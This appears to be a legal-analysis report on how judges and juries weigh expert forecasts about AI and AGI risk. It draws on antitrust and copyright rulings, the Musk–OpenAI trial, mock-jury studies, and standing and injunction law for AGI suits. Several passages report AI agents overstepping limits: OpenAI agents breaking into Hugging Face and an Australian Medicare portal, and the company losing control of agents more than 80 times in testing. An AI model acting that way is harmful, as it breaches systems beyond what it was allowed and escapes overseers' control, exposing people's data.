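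### Generative AI and Google's monopoly

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make it the default search engine. He then had to choose an order that would restore competition. The choice depended heavily on how generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would change search. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte".

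The history of the case explains the judge's caution. No witness at the first trial, in autumn 2023, testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 made that threat central to the case.

Mehta relied heavily on data about how people were already using chatbots and search engines. Google had estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app 140 million, so Google did not dominate the chatbot market. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since it began adding AI-written summaries to its results. Mehta concluded that chatbots might eventually challenge search engines but were not yet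 close to replacing them.

The government and a group of states asked Judge Mehta to forbid nearly all of Google's payments for default placement. Google had paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, predicted that a ban could shift 31 percent of searches to competitors. Mehta found this too speculative. Chipty had assumed that phone makers and others would switch to a search engine that still paid them, but she admitted that some might keep Google at first because it was better.

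Mehta was less demanding about predictions of harm. Mozilla's finance chief feared that losing the payments could put Firefox out of business, and phone companies warned of higher prices and fewer new features. Mehta wrote that he could not say with any certainty whether these things would happen, but that the risk was "far from small" and reason enough to refuse the ban.

Many of these warnings came from companies that received Google's money, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Mehta also had some better evidence, since economists on both sides expected the payments to fall at first if Google could not compete. He also cited the principle that judges should not impose an antitrust remedy without a fairly clear idea of its effects. But this principle favors leaving things as they are, because the side that wants action has to show that it will probably work, while the other side may only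 need to show a serious risk of harm.

Mehta also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Instead, he banned exclusive contracts, limited default agreements to one year and ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors. The plaintiffs wanted the order to last up to ten years and Google wanted three. Mehta chose six because AI was changing so fast that a ten-year order might become outdated. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes his statement that he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition did not recover.

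Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that the judge overrated the new competitors, since none had a customer base close to Google's and Google was adding AI to everything it sold. This is a reasonable objection to his forecast, but it doesn't affect his main reasons for refusing to order the sale of Chrome, which were that the plaintiffs had not tied Google's dominance closely enough to its illegal contracts and that separating the browser from Google would be technically risky.

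Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), and Google wants it to overturn the finding that Google broke the law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026. By then, more than a year of new evidence about AI and search will have built up since Mehta's decision.

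### The predicted flood of AI-written books

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama models. Meta claimed fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. A court deciding fair use considers, among other things, the effect on the potential market for the original work, so the judge also had to think about the future.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits in the same federal district as Gonzalez Rogers, ruled for Meta in June 2025. He found two of the authors' arguments weak. They said Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but it could not reproduce enough to matter. They also said Meta had deprived them of license fees for AI training, but he did not think copyright law entitled them to that market.

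Chhabria thought a third argument could have won. A company that trains a model on books may let people produce endless competing books with little effort, and readers may then buy fewer of the originals. He thought the danger would vary by type of book. Large numbers of AI-written romance or spy novels might do little harm to a famous author but could keep an unknown one from finding readers.

The authors had barely raised this argument and had no evidence for it. They could have shown how many AI-written books were already on sale, whether these were similar to their own, and whether sales of comparable books had suffered. Meta's expert had analyzed the authors' sales and found no effect. That analysis is little help in predicting what would happen if many more AI-written books went on sale, but it was the only real evidence either side had offered. Chhabria wrote that with better evidence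 the authors might have reached a jury on the question, or even won without a trial.

Chhabria clearly believed that the harm was likely in many cases, but he still ruled against the authors. A party relying on an AGI expert could likewise lose before a sympathetic judge. A plausible account of how harm would occur doesn't replace evidence that it is occurring or about to occur, and a judge may not substitute his or her own expectations for that evidence.

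### Did Musk's two experts face the same standard?

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Gonzalez Rogers excluded the extinction probabilities in Stuart Russell's report. She admitted an estimate by C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist, that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions, although that figure was also hard to verify. Musk had donated $38 million. Wazzan's calculations gave Musk a claim to between $79 billion and $134 billion of OpenAI's and Microsoft's gains, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026).

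Wazzan based the percentage on four factors:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI had received before he left in 2018;
- the stake proposed for him in a draft ownership table that the founders drew up in 2017;
- his current stake in xAI;
- his contributions other than money.

OpenAI and Microsoft called Wazzan's method "made up" and his results "unverifiable". Judge Gonzalez Rogers said of his estimate at the March hearing, "Do I find it convincing? Not really." Local News Matters reported that she pressed Musk's lawyers on what qualified Wazzan to value a start-up, and seemed satisfied when she heard that he had worked as a venture capitalist and funded several companies.

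In her order for the Northern District of California, the judge explained that the question was whether the expert's method was reliable, not whether she agreed with him. His report explained why each factor mattered and how the factors led to the range. She excused the lack of an accepted method because start-ups are hard to value and the facts of the case were unusual. She treated the complaint that he had picked convenient factors as affecting only the weight of his testimony.

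She arguably treated the two experts consistently. Wazzan adopted his number and could answer questions about every step, while Russell had not adopted the extinction probabilities or worked out where they came from. The numbers also served different purposes. If Musk won, someone would have to estimate the defendants' gains, and courts accept approximation when a calculation is unavoidable. Nobody had to know the probability of extinction to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The extinction probabilities could also make jurors fear for their families, which a large sum of money would not do, even if it was implausible.

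The argument against her ruling is that she excused a kind of weakness in Wazzan's work that usually gets a forecast excluded. Nobody can rerun OpenAI's history without Musk, so Wazzan's percentage, like a probability of extinction, has no known error rate. Two of his factors are also questionable. The founders never adopted the 2017 table, and Musk's stake in xAI, a company he started and controls, is weak evidence of what he contributed to a nonprofit he left after little more than two years. Relying on these factors resembles Skorheim's choice of the six market leaders for comparison. If Wazzan chose his factors because they were convenient, that is a fault in his method, which Rule 702 requires the judge to examine. Huge figures can also mislead jurors by making a much smaller award seem modest.

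The first argument is stronger if we consider only the numbers, because Wazzan could defend his own estimate. But Gonzalez Rogers allowed his novel method because the subject was new and uncertain. AGI research is also new and uncertain, so she could have allowed Russell's opinion on catastrophe for the same reason, without the probabilities he took from others.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so nobody had to decide whether Wazzan's estimate was right. Gonzalez Rogers had said that she would probably treat any figure the jurors reached as advice and set the amount herself, which made it less risky to admit an estimate she found unconvincing.

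### Sworn claims about what AI can do now

Judges have also had to assess claims about existing AI systems. In early 2026 the US defense department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses said in sworn statements that the company could not do this once the model was running on the government's secure systems.

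In March Judge Rita Lin, also of the Northern District of California, temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. She saw no legitimate basis for inferring from a company's open insistence on limits that it would become a saboteur. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, mainly because it did not want to interfere with military purchasing during a conflict. Both decisions were preliminary, and the judges largely did not have to decide what Anthropic could technically do.

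The sworn claim about remote access was much easier to check than a forecast, because an engineer could inspect the system. The government's other claim, that Anthropic would use such access against the military, was a prediction about people. Lin assessed it by looking at how Anthropic had behaved, much as Marrero had assessed T-Mobile's plans. A dispute about a future AI system would be harder to judge, because it would be uncertain how both the system and its developer would behave.

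### Old documents, short forecasts and orders that can change

Judges have good reason to prefer documents written before anyone expected a lawsuit. In the earlier case that the Supreme Court of California distinguished from Sargon's, the expert had used projections from before the dispute, and the company's growth had exceeded them, so nobody could say that its managers had inflated the figures to win damages. Wazzan's use of the 2017 ownership table had a similar advantage, even though the founders never adopted it. In an AGI case, a developer's internal forecast of what its next model could do would probably persuade a judge more than a forecast that either side had paid for.

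The preference for internal documents has two drawbacks. First, a developer that discourages its staff from writing about danger will have fewer damaging documents to hand over. Mehta noted that Google had made "aggressive efforts to avoid creating a paper trail". Second, documents about AI go out of date quickly. An internal memo that honestly concluded in 2023 that chatbots were no threat to search would have been little use to Mehta two years later.

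Short forecasts are easier to defend because less can change before the predicted date. Marrero gave particular weight to what T-Mobile would do soon after the merger, and Mehta asked what phone makers would do on "day one" of a payment ban. But a short forecast can miss later benefits that outweigh the initial harm. Chipty expected a payment ban to benefit consumers eventually but could not say when, and Mehta gave more weight to the earlier harm.

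Judges who are unsure also tend to choose orders they can change later. In September 2026, a federal judge in Virginia refused to break up Google's advertising technology business and instead ordered changes to its conduct, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. A judge can tighten conduct rules that fail, but would find it very hard to reverse a breakup.

In a case about AGI, a developer could argue that a court should wait for better evidence before stopping its work. The plaintiff could reply that a judge can lift a six-month delay at any time, but can't undo a catastrophe or recall a model that people have already copied. In the Google case, Judge Mehta could wait to see whether competition recovered because he could still impose the payment ban if it didn't.

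## How do jurors weigh expert predictions?

No jury has returned a verdict that depended on the risk of AGI. The jurors in Oakland decided their case on the filing deadline, and none seems to have given an interview since. Most of what researchers know about how jurors treat forecasts comes from mock trials, in which volunteers read or listen to a shortened case and give a verdict.

Jurors in mock trials are often student volunteers, nobody loses money or goes to prison, and weeks of evidence are cut to an hour or two. Many studies also leave out deliberation. But mock trials let researchers change one detail, such as an expert's fee, and keep everything else the same. The results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size in a real courtroom. The main experiments concern violent offenders, chemicals and DNA, so applying their results to AI requires a further inference.

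### Personal judgment or statistics?

In *Barefoot*, the Supreme Court trusted jurors to tell good predictions of violence from bad ones. *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making* (Krauss and Sales, 2001) tested that assumption on undergraduates. The students read about a capital case in which an expert predicted whether the defendant would be violent again. Some read a prediction based on clinical opinion, meaning the expert's personal experience and judgment. Others read one based on an actuarial method, which calculates the risk with a statistical formula and is generally more accurate.

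Both kinds of testimony made the students rate the defendant as more dangerous, but clinical opinion had the greater effect, according to Cox's (2014) account of the experiment in *Information Processing, Psychopathy, and Juror Decision Making in a Capital Murder Case*. The students rated the two kinds as equally scientific and thought both had influenced their verdicts equally, so they were probably unaware that clinical opinion had swayed them more.

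Each student then received one of four rebuttals. In two, a lawyer attacked either the expert's credibility or the content of the testimony. In the other two, a second expert disagreed, using either clinical opinion or statistics. The students still preferred clinical opinion, and Krauss and Sales found little evidence that any one rebuttal worked better than the others.

In 2003 Krauss and Lee repeated the experiment with fifteen minutes of group discussion. Students again favored clinical opinion. The statistical testimony raised their estimates of the danger at first, but the estimates fell back to their original level after the discussion.

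Cox got a different result from students and members of the public, who read a case based on *Coble*. The two sides' experts always used opposite methods. Which method the prosecution's expert used made no significant difference to the danger ratings or the sentence, although jurors who prefer clinical opinion should have found the defendant more dangerous when that expert relied on it. The method did affect how psychopathic the defendant seemed. The preference may be weaker than the 2001 experiment suggests, or it may matter less when jurors hear both methods in the same trial.

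An AI researcher who predicts disaster based on decades in the field resembles the clinician, and one who extends METR's trend in time horizons resembles the statistician. If jurors' preference for the clinician carries over, they will give more credit to the first researcher's forecast, which is harder to check. But clinicians may appeal to jurors partly because they seem to understand the particular defendant, and nobody can claim that familiarity with a system that doesn't exist.

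### Cross-examination and opposing experts

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, came closer to a real trial by forming 192 students into 32 juries of six, which deliberated for up to half an hour. As in *Joiner*, a worker blamed PCBs for his cancer. Two experts described rat studies that reached opposite conclusions. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. The researchers varied which side had the better study.

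Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6.

| What the lawyers attacked | Expert | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and fees only | Better study | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Credentials and fees only | Weaker study | 4.88 | 4.36 |
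| Flaws in the weaker study as well | Better study | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Flaws in the weaker study as well | Weaker study | 4.45 | 3.52 |

Before deliberation, the average juror barely distinguished between the experts, even after hearing what was wrong with the weaker study. Discussion widened the gap between the experts to about 1.5 points in the juries that had heard about the flaws, compared with 0.4 in the others. This is fairly good evidence that cross-examination on the substance helps, as long as jurors discuss it. Even so, 19 of the 32 juries did not reach the verdict that the better study supported, some because they ran out of time.

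Personal attacks also had some use. Jurors who favored the better expert were more persuasive when they also brought up things like credentials and fees, perhaps because these are easier to discuss than control groups. For an AI expert, the equivalent of the useful cross-examination would be to ask why a laboratory test of one model predicts how a later one will behave. Calling the expert a "doomer", as OpenAI's lawyers did in their motion against Russell, invites jurors to judge the person instead.

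Calling an opposing expert seems to work less well. Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors a written trial in which the quality of the defense expert's research varied. The jurors read either no reply from a prosecution expert, a standard reply, or one that addressed the defense expert's methods. The opposing expert made jurors more skeptical of all the expert testimony without making them better at noticing flaws. In a civil case about AGI, that skepticism would usually hurt the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof. Jurors who decided that the experts canceled each other out, as Judge Marrero did in the T-Mobile case, would have to find for the developer unless other evidence proved the plaintiff's case.

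Some jurors can recognize good evidence but don't act on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently follow those ratings.

### Fees, fluency and the judge's approval

In *Hired Gun Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) reported three experiments on how jurors react to an expert's pay, credentials and previous court appearances. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who earned high fees and testified often. The effect was strongest when the testimony was complex, presumably because jurors who can't follow an argument look for other reasons to trust or distrust the expert.

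Testimony about AGI is complex, and Russell charged thousands of dollars an hour. But hardly anyone has testified often about AGI, so its experts don't yet fit the full profile that jurors disliked, which combined high pay with frequent testimony. That could change if lawyers keep calling the same few researchers.

More recent research suggests that jurors care less about who the expert is than about whether the explanation satisfies them. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,853 online participants read about a murder case where an expert matched DNA from the victim's car to the defendant. A doctorate made the expert seem more knowledgeable than a bachelor's degree did but had no significant effect on verdicts. Participants who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to convict. Each extra point on a seven-point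 satisfaction scale was associated with 44 to 88 percent higher odds of a guilty verdict.

That link could partly run the other way, since people who already think a defendant is guilty may be more easily satisfied by the evidence against him. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore rewrote the testimony to be more hesitant, casual and muddled, keeping the same facts and conclusion. *The Message or the Messenger* reports that the clearer version made the expert seem more knowledgeable but had no overall effect on verdicts. The rewriting lowered satisfaction only slightly, from 6.06 to 5.67, so a worse explanation might still have affected verdicts.

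The first experiment also included an expert with a doctorate who was hired to review another person's lab work. The researchers found no difference between him and the other experts with doctorates. This doesn't contradict the hired-gun research, because his description didn't mention a large fee or a long record of testifying. Across all experts in that experiment, participants were somewhat more likely to convict when the expert had been closer to the evidence, but the second experiment did not reproduce this effect.

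Safety researchers who admit uncertainty might worry about losing to a confident opponent. The DNA experiments only weakly support that fear, because they varied the expert's confidence and clarity together, and an expert can express uncertainty clearly.

Jurors may also trust an expert because the judge allowed the testimony. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (Schweitzer and Saks, 2009) reports two experiments in which people were less critical of scientific evidence, and more persuaded by it, when they met it in a trial than when they met the same evidence elsewhere. Telling them that the judge had reviewed it made no further difference. Schweitzer and Saks concluded that jurors already assume judges check evidence for quality. However, people may simply take evidence more seriously in a trial, whatever they think the judge has done.

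If the researchers are right, a judge who admits a shaky AGI forecast and relies on cross-examination to expose its faults also makes the forecast more believable. This supports Judge Christen's view that judges may not leave the jury to check reliability.

### Percentages and phrases

People often find numerical risks hard to interpret. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* describes laypeople struggling with percentages, frequencies and likelihood ratios in testimony about violence, and suggests that categories such as "high risk" may be preferable. Even professionals react differently to the same number in different forms. In 2000 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41 percent refused to discharge the patient, but only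 21 percent refused when they read that the patient had a 20 percent chance of becoming violent. The "20 of every 100" wording probably makes people picture violent patients.

An AGI expert has less choice in how to state a probability, because "5 out of 100" implies a hundred comparable cases and there is only one human race. A lawyer who told jurors to imagine a hundred Earths, five of them lifeless, would state a 5 percent probability correctly but make it much more frightening.

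Expressing probabilities in words avoids this problem, but people disagree about what the words mean. Legal standards often use phrases such as "substantial risk" or "high probability", and *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* gives examples from mental health law. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers of climate reports took "very likely" to mean a considerably lower probability than the 90 percent or more that the IPCC intends.

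In Musk's case, Gonzalez Rogers excluded the percentages but admitted Russell's opinion that AI carries "substantial risks". One juror could take that to mean a 1 percent chance and another a 50 percent chance, and neither would know that they disagreed. The phrase is less alarming than a percentage chance of extinction, but it is also harder for jurors to examine.

### What potential jurors already think about AI

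Americans are more often pessimistic than optimistic about AI. In a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 39 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 18 percent a positive one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another 35 percent expected good and bad effects to balance. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent were negative and 9 percent positive, while heavy users split evenly at 29 percent each. Of all respondents, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

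Other polls from 2026 had similar results. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. YouGov (2026) asked people how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose more than one answer; 54 percent chose "cautious" and 47 percent "concerned". None of these results measures fear of extinction, and someone who worries about losing a job to AI may think the idea of a machine takeover is absurd.

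Lawyers and their consultants have studied jurors more directly, but they sell advice on handling juries, so they benefit from findings that make juries look hard to handle. DOAR (2026), a litigation consultancy, surveyed 1,010 people eligible for jury service. Two-thirds said that companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. People familiar with AI were less likely to blame the company, and this result is easier to believe because it fits the pattern in the Annenberg survey.

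Some of the hostility is toward large companies in general. The law firm Orrick (2026) surveyed over 1,100 potential jurors in 2025, and 47 percent said they were biased against large corporations, nearly double the share in 2018. In another survey, reported in ABA Journal's *Lawyers defending corporations have tough job, survey finds*, 56 percent said they would tend to favor the individual in a lawsuit against a large corporation, while 10 percent said they would tend to favor the corporation. Both surveys measured people's attitudes before they had heard any evidence.

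Jury consultant Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected behavior by an AI system as something the company should have foreseen, and so as proof of inadequate safeguards. This is a professional opinion, not an experimental finding. If it is right, a plaintiff may need less help from a forecasting expert after an incident than before one.

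Jury selection in Oakland showed some of these attitudes. The judge and lawyers questioned 40 people for five hours and chose nine, according to Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026). *Musk-OpenAI Jury Picked As Tech Billionaire Faces Juror Heat* (Atkins, 2026) reported that many criticized Musk, with one calling him a "world-class jerk", but that prospective jurors also worried that AI would replace jobs. Musk's lawyer read out insults from the jurors' questionnaires and asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the people who had written them. She refused, according to Daily Journal's *Judge seats jury in Musk-OpenAI trial after bias challenges* (2026).

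WIRED's *Some Musk v. Altman Jurors Don't Like Elon Musk* reported that some of the jurors she seated had concerns about AI too, but promised to put them aside. Courts routinely rely on such promises, and jurors probably mean them. But the students in the 2001 experiment did not notice what had influenced them, so a sincere promise is only modest evidence that a juror can keep it.

### Would talk of extinction distort a verdict?

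OpenAI's lawyer feared that talk of existential risk would make jurors worry about their families. Under Rule 403, that worry matters only if it affects how they decide the case. No published experiment seems to have tested whether testimony about AI has that effect.

The closest research concerns reminders of death. In 1989 Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Half of the judges first answered questions about their own deaths. They set bail at $455 on average, and the others set it at $50. If the effect is real, fear could distort legal decisions even in a trial without a jury. But the sample was tiny, and in 2022 a project involving more than a dozen laboratories failed to reproduce another well-known effect of thinking about death.

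The evidence better supports a more general concern, that jurors give predictions of danger the wrong weight. In the 2001 experiment, clinical opinion influenced the students more than statistics did, and rebuttal did not correct this. A judge could tell jurors to use testimony about catastrophe only for a limited purpose, but some might not obey. In the Orrick survey, 65 percent said they would follow their own view of what was right over the judge's instructions, up from 52 percent in 2022. Fewer might do so in a jury room with other people watching.

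The opposing view is that jurors cope with frightening evidence all the time. They hear about murders and sexual assaults and still have to decide whether the prosecution has proved its case. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a systematic review, recounts a finding that jurors who heard expert testimony still used their own judgment instead of simply deferring to the expert. One verdict proves little, but the jurors in Oakland heard Musk say that AI could kill everyone and still decided the case based on a deadline.

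Excluding the expert also leaves jurors with their existing beliefs. Hearing that the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent might reassure a juror as worried as the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk, but terrify one who had never thought about extinction. Nobody knows which kind of juror is more common.

Fear would not always favor the same side. A frightened juror in Oakland had no obvious reason to prefer Musk, who was building advanced AI himself. In a lawsuit by a family against an AI developer, fear would help the family, and so would jurors' general preference for individuals over corporations. OpenAI's argument would be most plausible in such a case, although testimony about the danger would probably also be more relevant.

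A judge can exclude testimony under Rule 403 without scientific proof that it would prejudice jurors, but researchers could test OpenAI's argument fairly cheaply. They could give mock juries a contract dispute in which the plaintiff had clearly sued too late, and let only half of them hear an expert describe how AI might cause human extinction. If the juries that heard the expert were more willing to ignore the deadline, the result would support the OpenAI lawyer's concern about prejudice.

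## What would experts have to prove in a case about AGI risk itself?

Judge Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that a federal court might one day hold a trial on the safety risks of AI or, as NTD also quoted her, on whether AI "has damaged humanity". No court has held one yet. But between June and November 2026, several states and nonprofits filed lawsuits, all in state courts, that come much closer to the subject than Musk's did. Some of the plaintiffs want a judge to restrict the development of new models.

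### The cases filed so far

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. In the complaint, he also asked the court to end a "dangerous public nuisance", meaning an activity that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or comfort. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On September 28, Uthmeier asked that court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. His evidence included break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at an Australian Medicare portal, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

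OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report published by Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, again mostly over ChatGPT. Some of them want the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). The states' experts would first have to persuade a judge to issue such an order. OpenAI's experts would then have to prove that the models are aligned to avoid the restrictions.

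The nonprofits' case is the closest to a trial on AGI. On November 12, four groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They sued under California's unfair competition law and allege that developing AGI at all is among the unlawful practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

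The nonprofits rely heavily on the executives' own warnings. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That is useful evidence that Anthropic knew of a danger, but Amodei did not say that "badly" meant extinction or explain how he reached the figure. The nonprofits also quote Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world. He made it some months before he helped found OpenAI, so OpenAI could argue that the statement was not its own.

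Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His case is mainly about the Hugging Face attack in July, which involved hundreds of agents over two and a half days. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. California's experts could support most of this with server logs and OpenAI's internal messages, without predicting anything about AGI.

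Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Those companies may therefore need experts to defend caution in that lawsuit while also defending the speed of their AI development in a case about AGI risk.

Plaintiffs need a forecast when they ask a court to act on a harm that has not happened. Suppose a judge accepted that AGI carried a 1 percent chance of human extinction every year, the low end of the range that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Stuart Russell. That figure could be more than enough under one legal test and nearly useless under another.

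### Who may bring the case?

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably reduce. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they had no standing, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The interception they feared required five things to happen, including the government choosing to target their contacts and a special court approving it. If each had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent.

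The Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and the following year, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, it treated such a risk as a sufficient alternative. It has never said what percentage is substantial. An expert on AGI would be wise to set out each step between a company's conduct and the disaster and support each with separate evidence, because a judge who follows *Clapper* will look for the weakest step.

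A very small probability of harm can be enough to bring a case when many people share the risk. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. An expert had estimated that the rule gave each person a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four members would get the cancer.

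The same inference fails for a 1 percent chance of human extinction this year, even though each member's risk of dying would be 2,000 times as high as that lifetime risk. Cancers caused by a thinner ozone layer strike people separately, so a few cases among half a million members are fairly predictable. Extinction would kill every member together, and at 1 percent a year it most likely won't happen in any given year. A judge would probably find standing based on expected harm, but might not if the question is whether any member will actually be hurt.

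The best precedent for a plaintiff is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases. Justice Stevens wrote that the "risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". He also accepted a partial remedy, since limiting emissions from new American cars would only slow global warming. That reasoning would help a plaintiff who can sue one AI company but not its foreign competitors. But the vote was again five to four, and Stevens relied partly on Massachusetts being a state that was losing its own coastline, so a private group could not count on the same treatment.

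If a court orders one AI company to stop, a less careful developer may take the lead, so the plaintiff's expert would also have to explain why the order would reduce the total risk. That is partly a question about business and international politics. The climate case mostly avoided this difficulty, because cutting pollution from American cars does not usually make other countries pollute more.

The nonprofits in San Francisco avoided most of these problems by suing in a state court. Swenson reported that they claim to have been injured by having to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. The US Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about abortion pills, that an organization cannot establish standing in federal court by spending its resources this way. But in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury under the unfair competition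 law, provided that the organization spent it on its existing mission and not on preparing to sue. The nonprofits may therefore be able to establish standing with staff records instead of the forecast they would have needed in federal court. State attorneys general usually don't need any injury of their own to sue under consumer protection laws.

### Stopping development before trial

Anyone who sues to prevent extinction needs the court to act before it happens. They could ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the defendant until the judge can decide the whole case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmentalists wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar during training off California because it could harm whales and dolphins. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely before the case ends, not just possible.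 The plaintiff must also show that they are likely to win, and the judge must weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

Extinction is irreparable, so an expert supporting a request for an emergency order would only have to show that it is likely to happen before trial. If the trial is two years away, a risk of 1 percent a year gives about a 2 percent chance of extinction before then, which few judges would call likely. At the same annual risk, extinction is more likely than not within 69 years, but that would not justify an emergency order now.

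An expert could try to solve this problem by identifying an earlier event that nobody could reverse, such as a company publishing a model that people could copy. The expert would have to show that the event was likely to happen before the trial, and that it would cause serious harm even if a court later ruled against the company.

Smaller harms are a more promising basis for an injunction. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI were still testing the same way, an expert could easily conclude that another incident was likely within two years. OpenAI's expert would presumably answer that the company had paused training and added safeguards. The experts would also disagree about whether the harm was irreparable, because OpenAI could pay to repair a company's servers but could not make stolen health records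 private again.

In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court found a forecast of harm sufficient for standing but not for an injunction. The US Agriculture Department had let farmers plant alfalfa engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup, and growers of ordinary alfalfa feared that bees would carry the engineered genes into their fields. The Court found this risk substantial enough for standing, partly because the growers would have to pay for testing even if the genes never arrived. But it overturned an order that had stopped almost all new planting, because the department might have allowed planting only far from the growers' fields, and the growers had not shown that such a limited decision was likely to harm them.

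A judge could ask an expert who wants to halt AI development why a narrower order would not be enough, such as one to disconnect test systems from the internet or require an outside inspector. The expert would have to explain why the danger would remain under that order, so evidence that AGI is dangerous in general would not be a sufficient answer.

*Winter* binds only federal courts, and some state courts are less strict. Florida courts have often presumed irreparable harm when the government enforces a law that protects the public. News From The States reported that Uthmeier alleged "irreparable injury to the public" in his complaint, but he may not need an expert to prove it.

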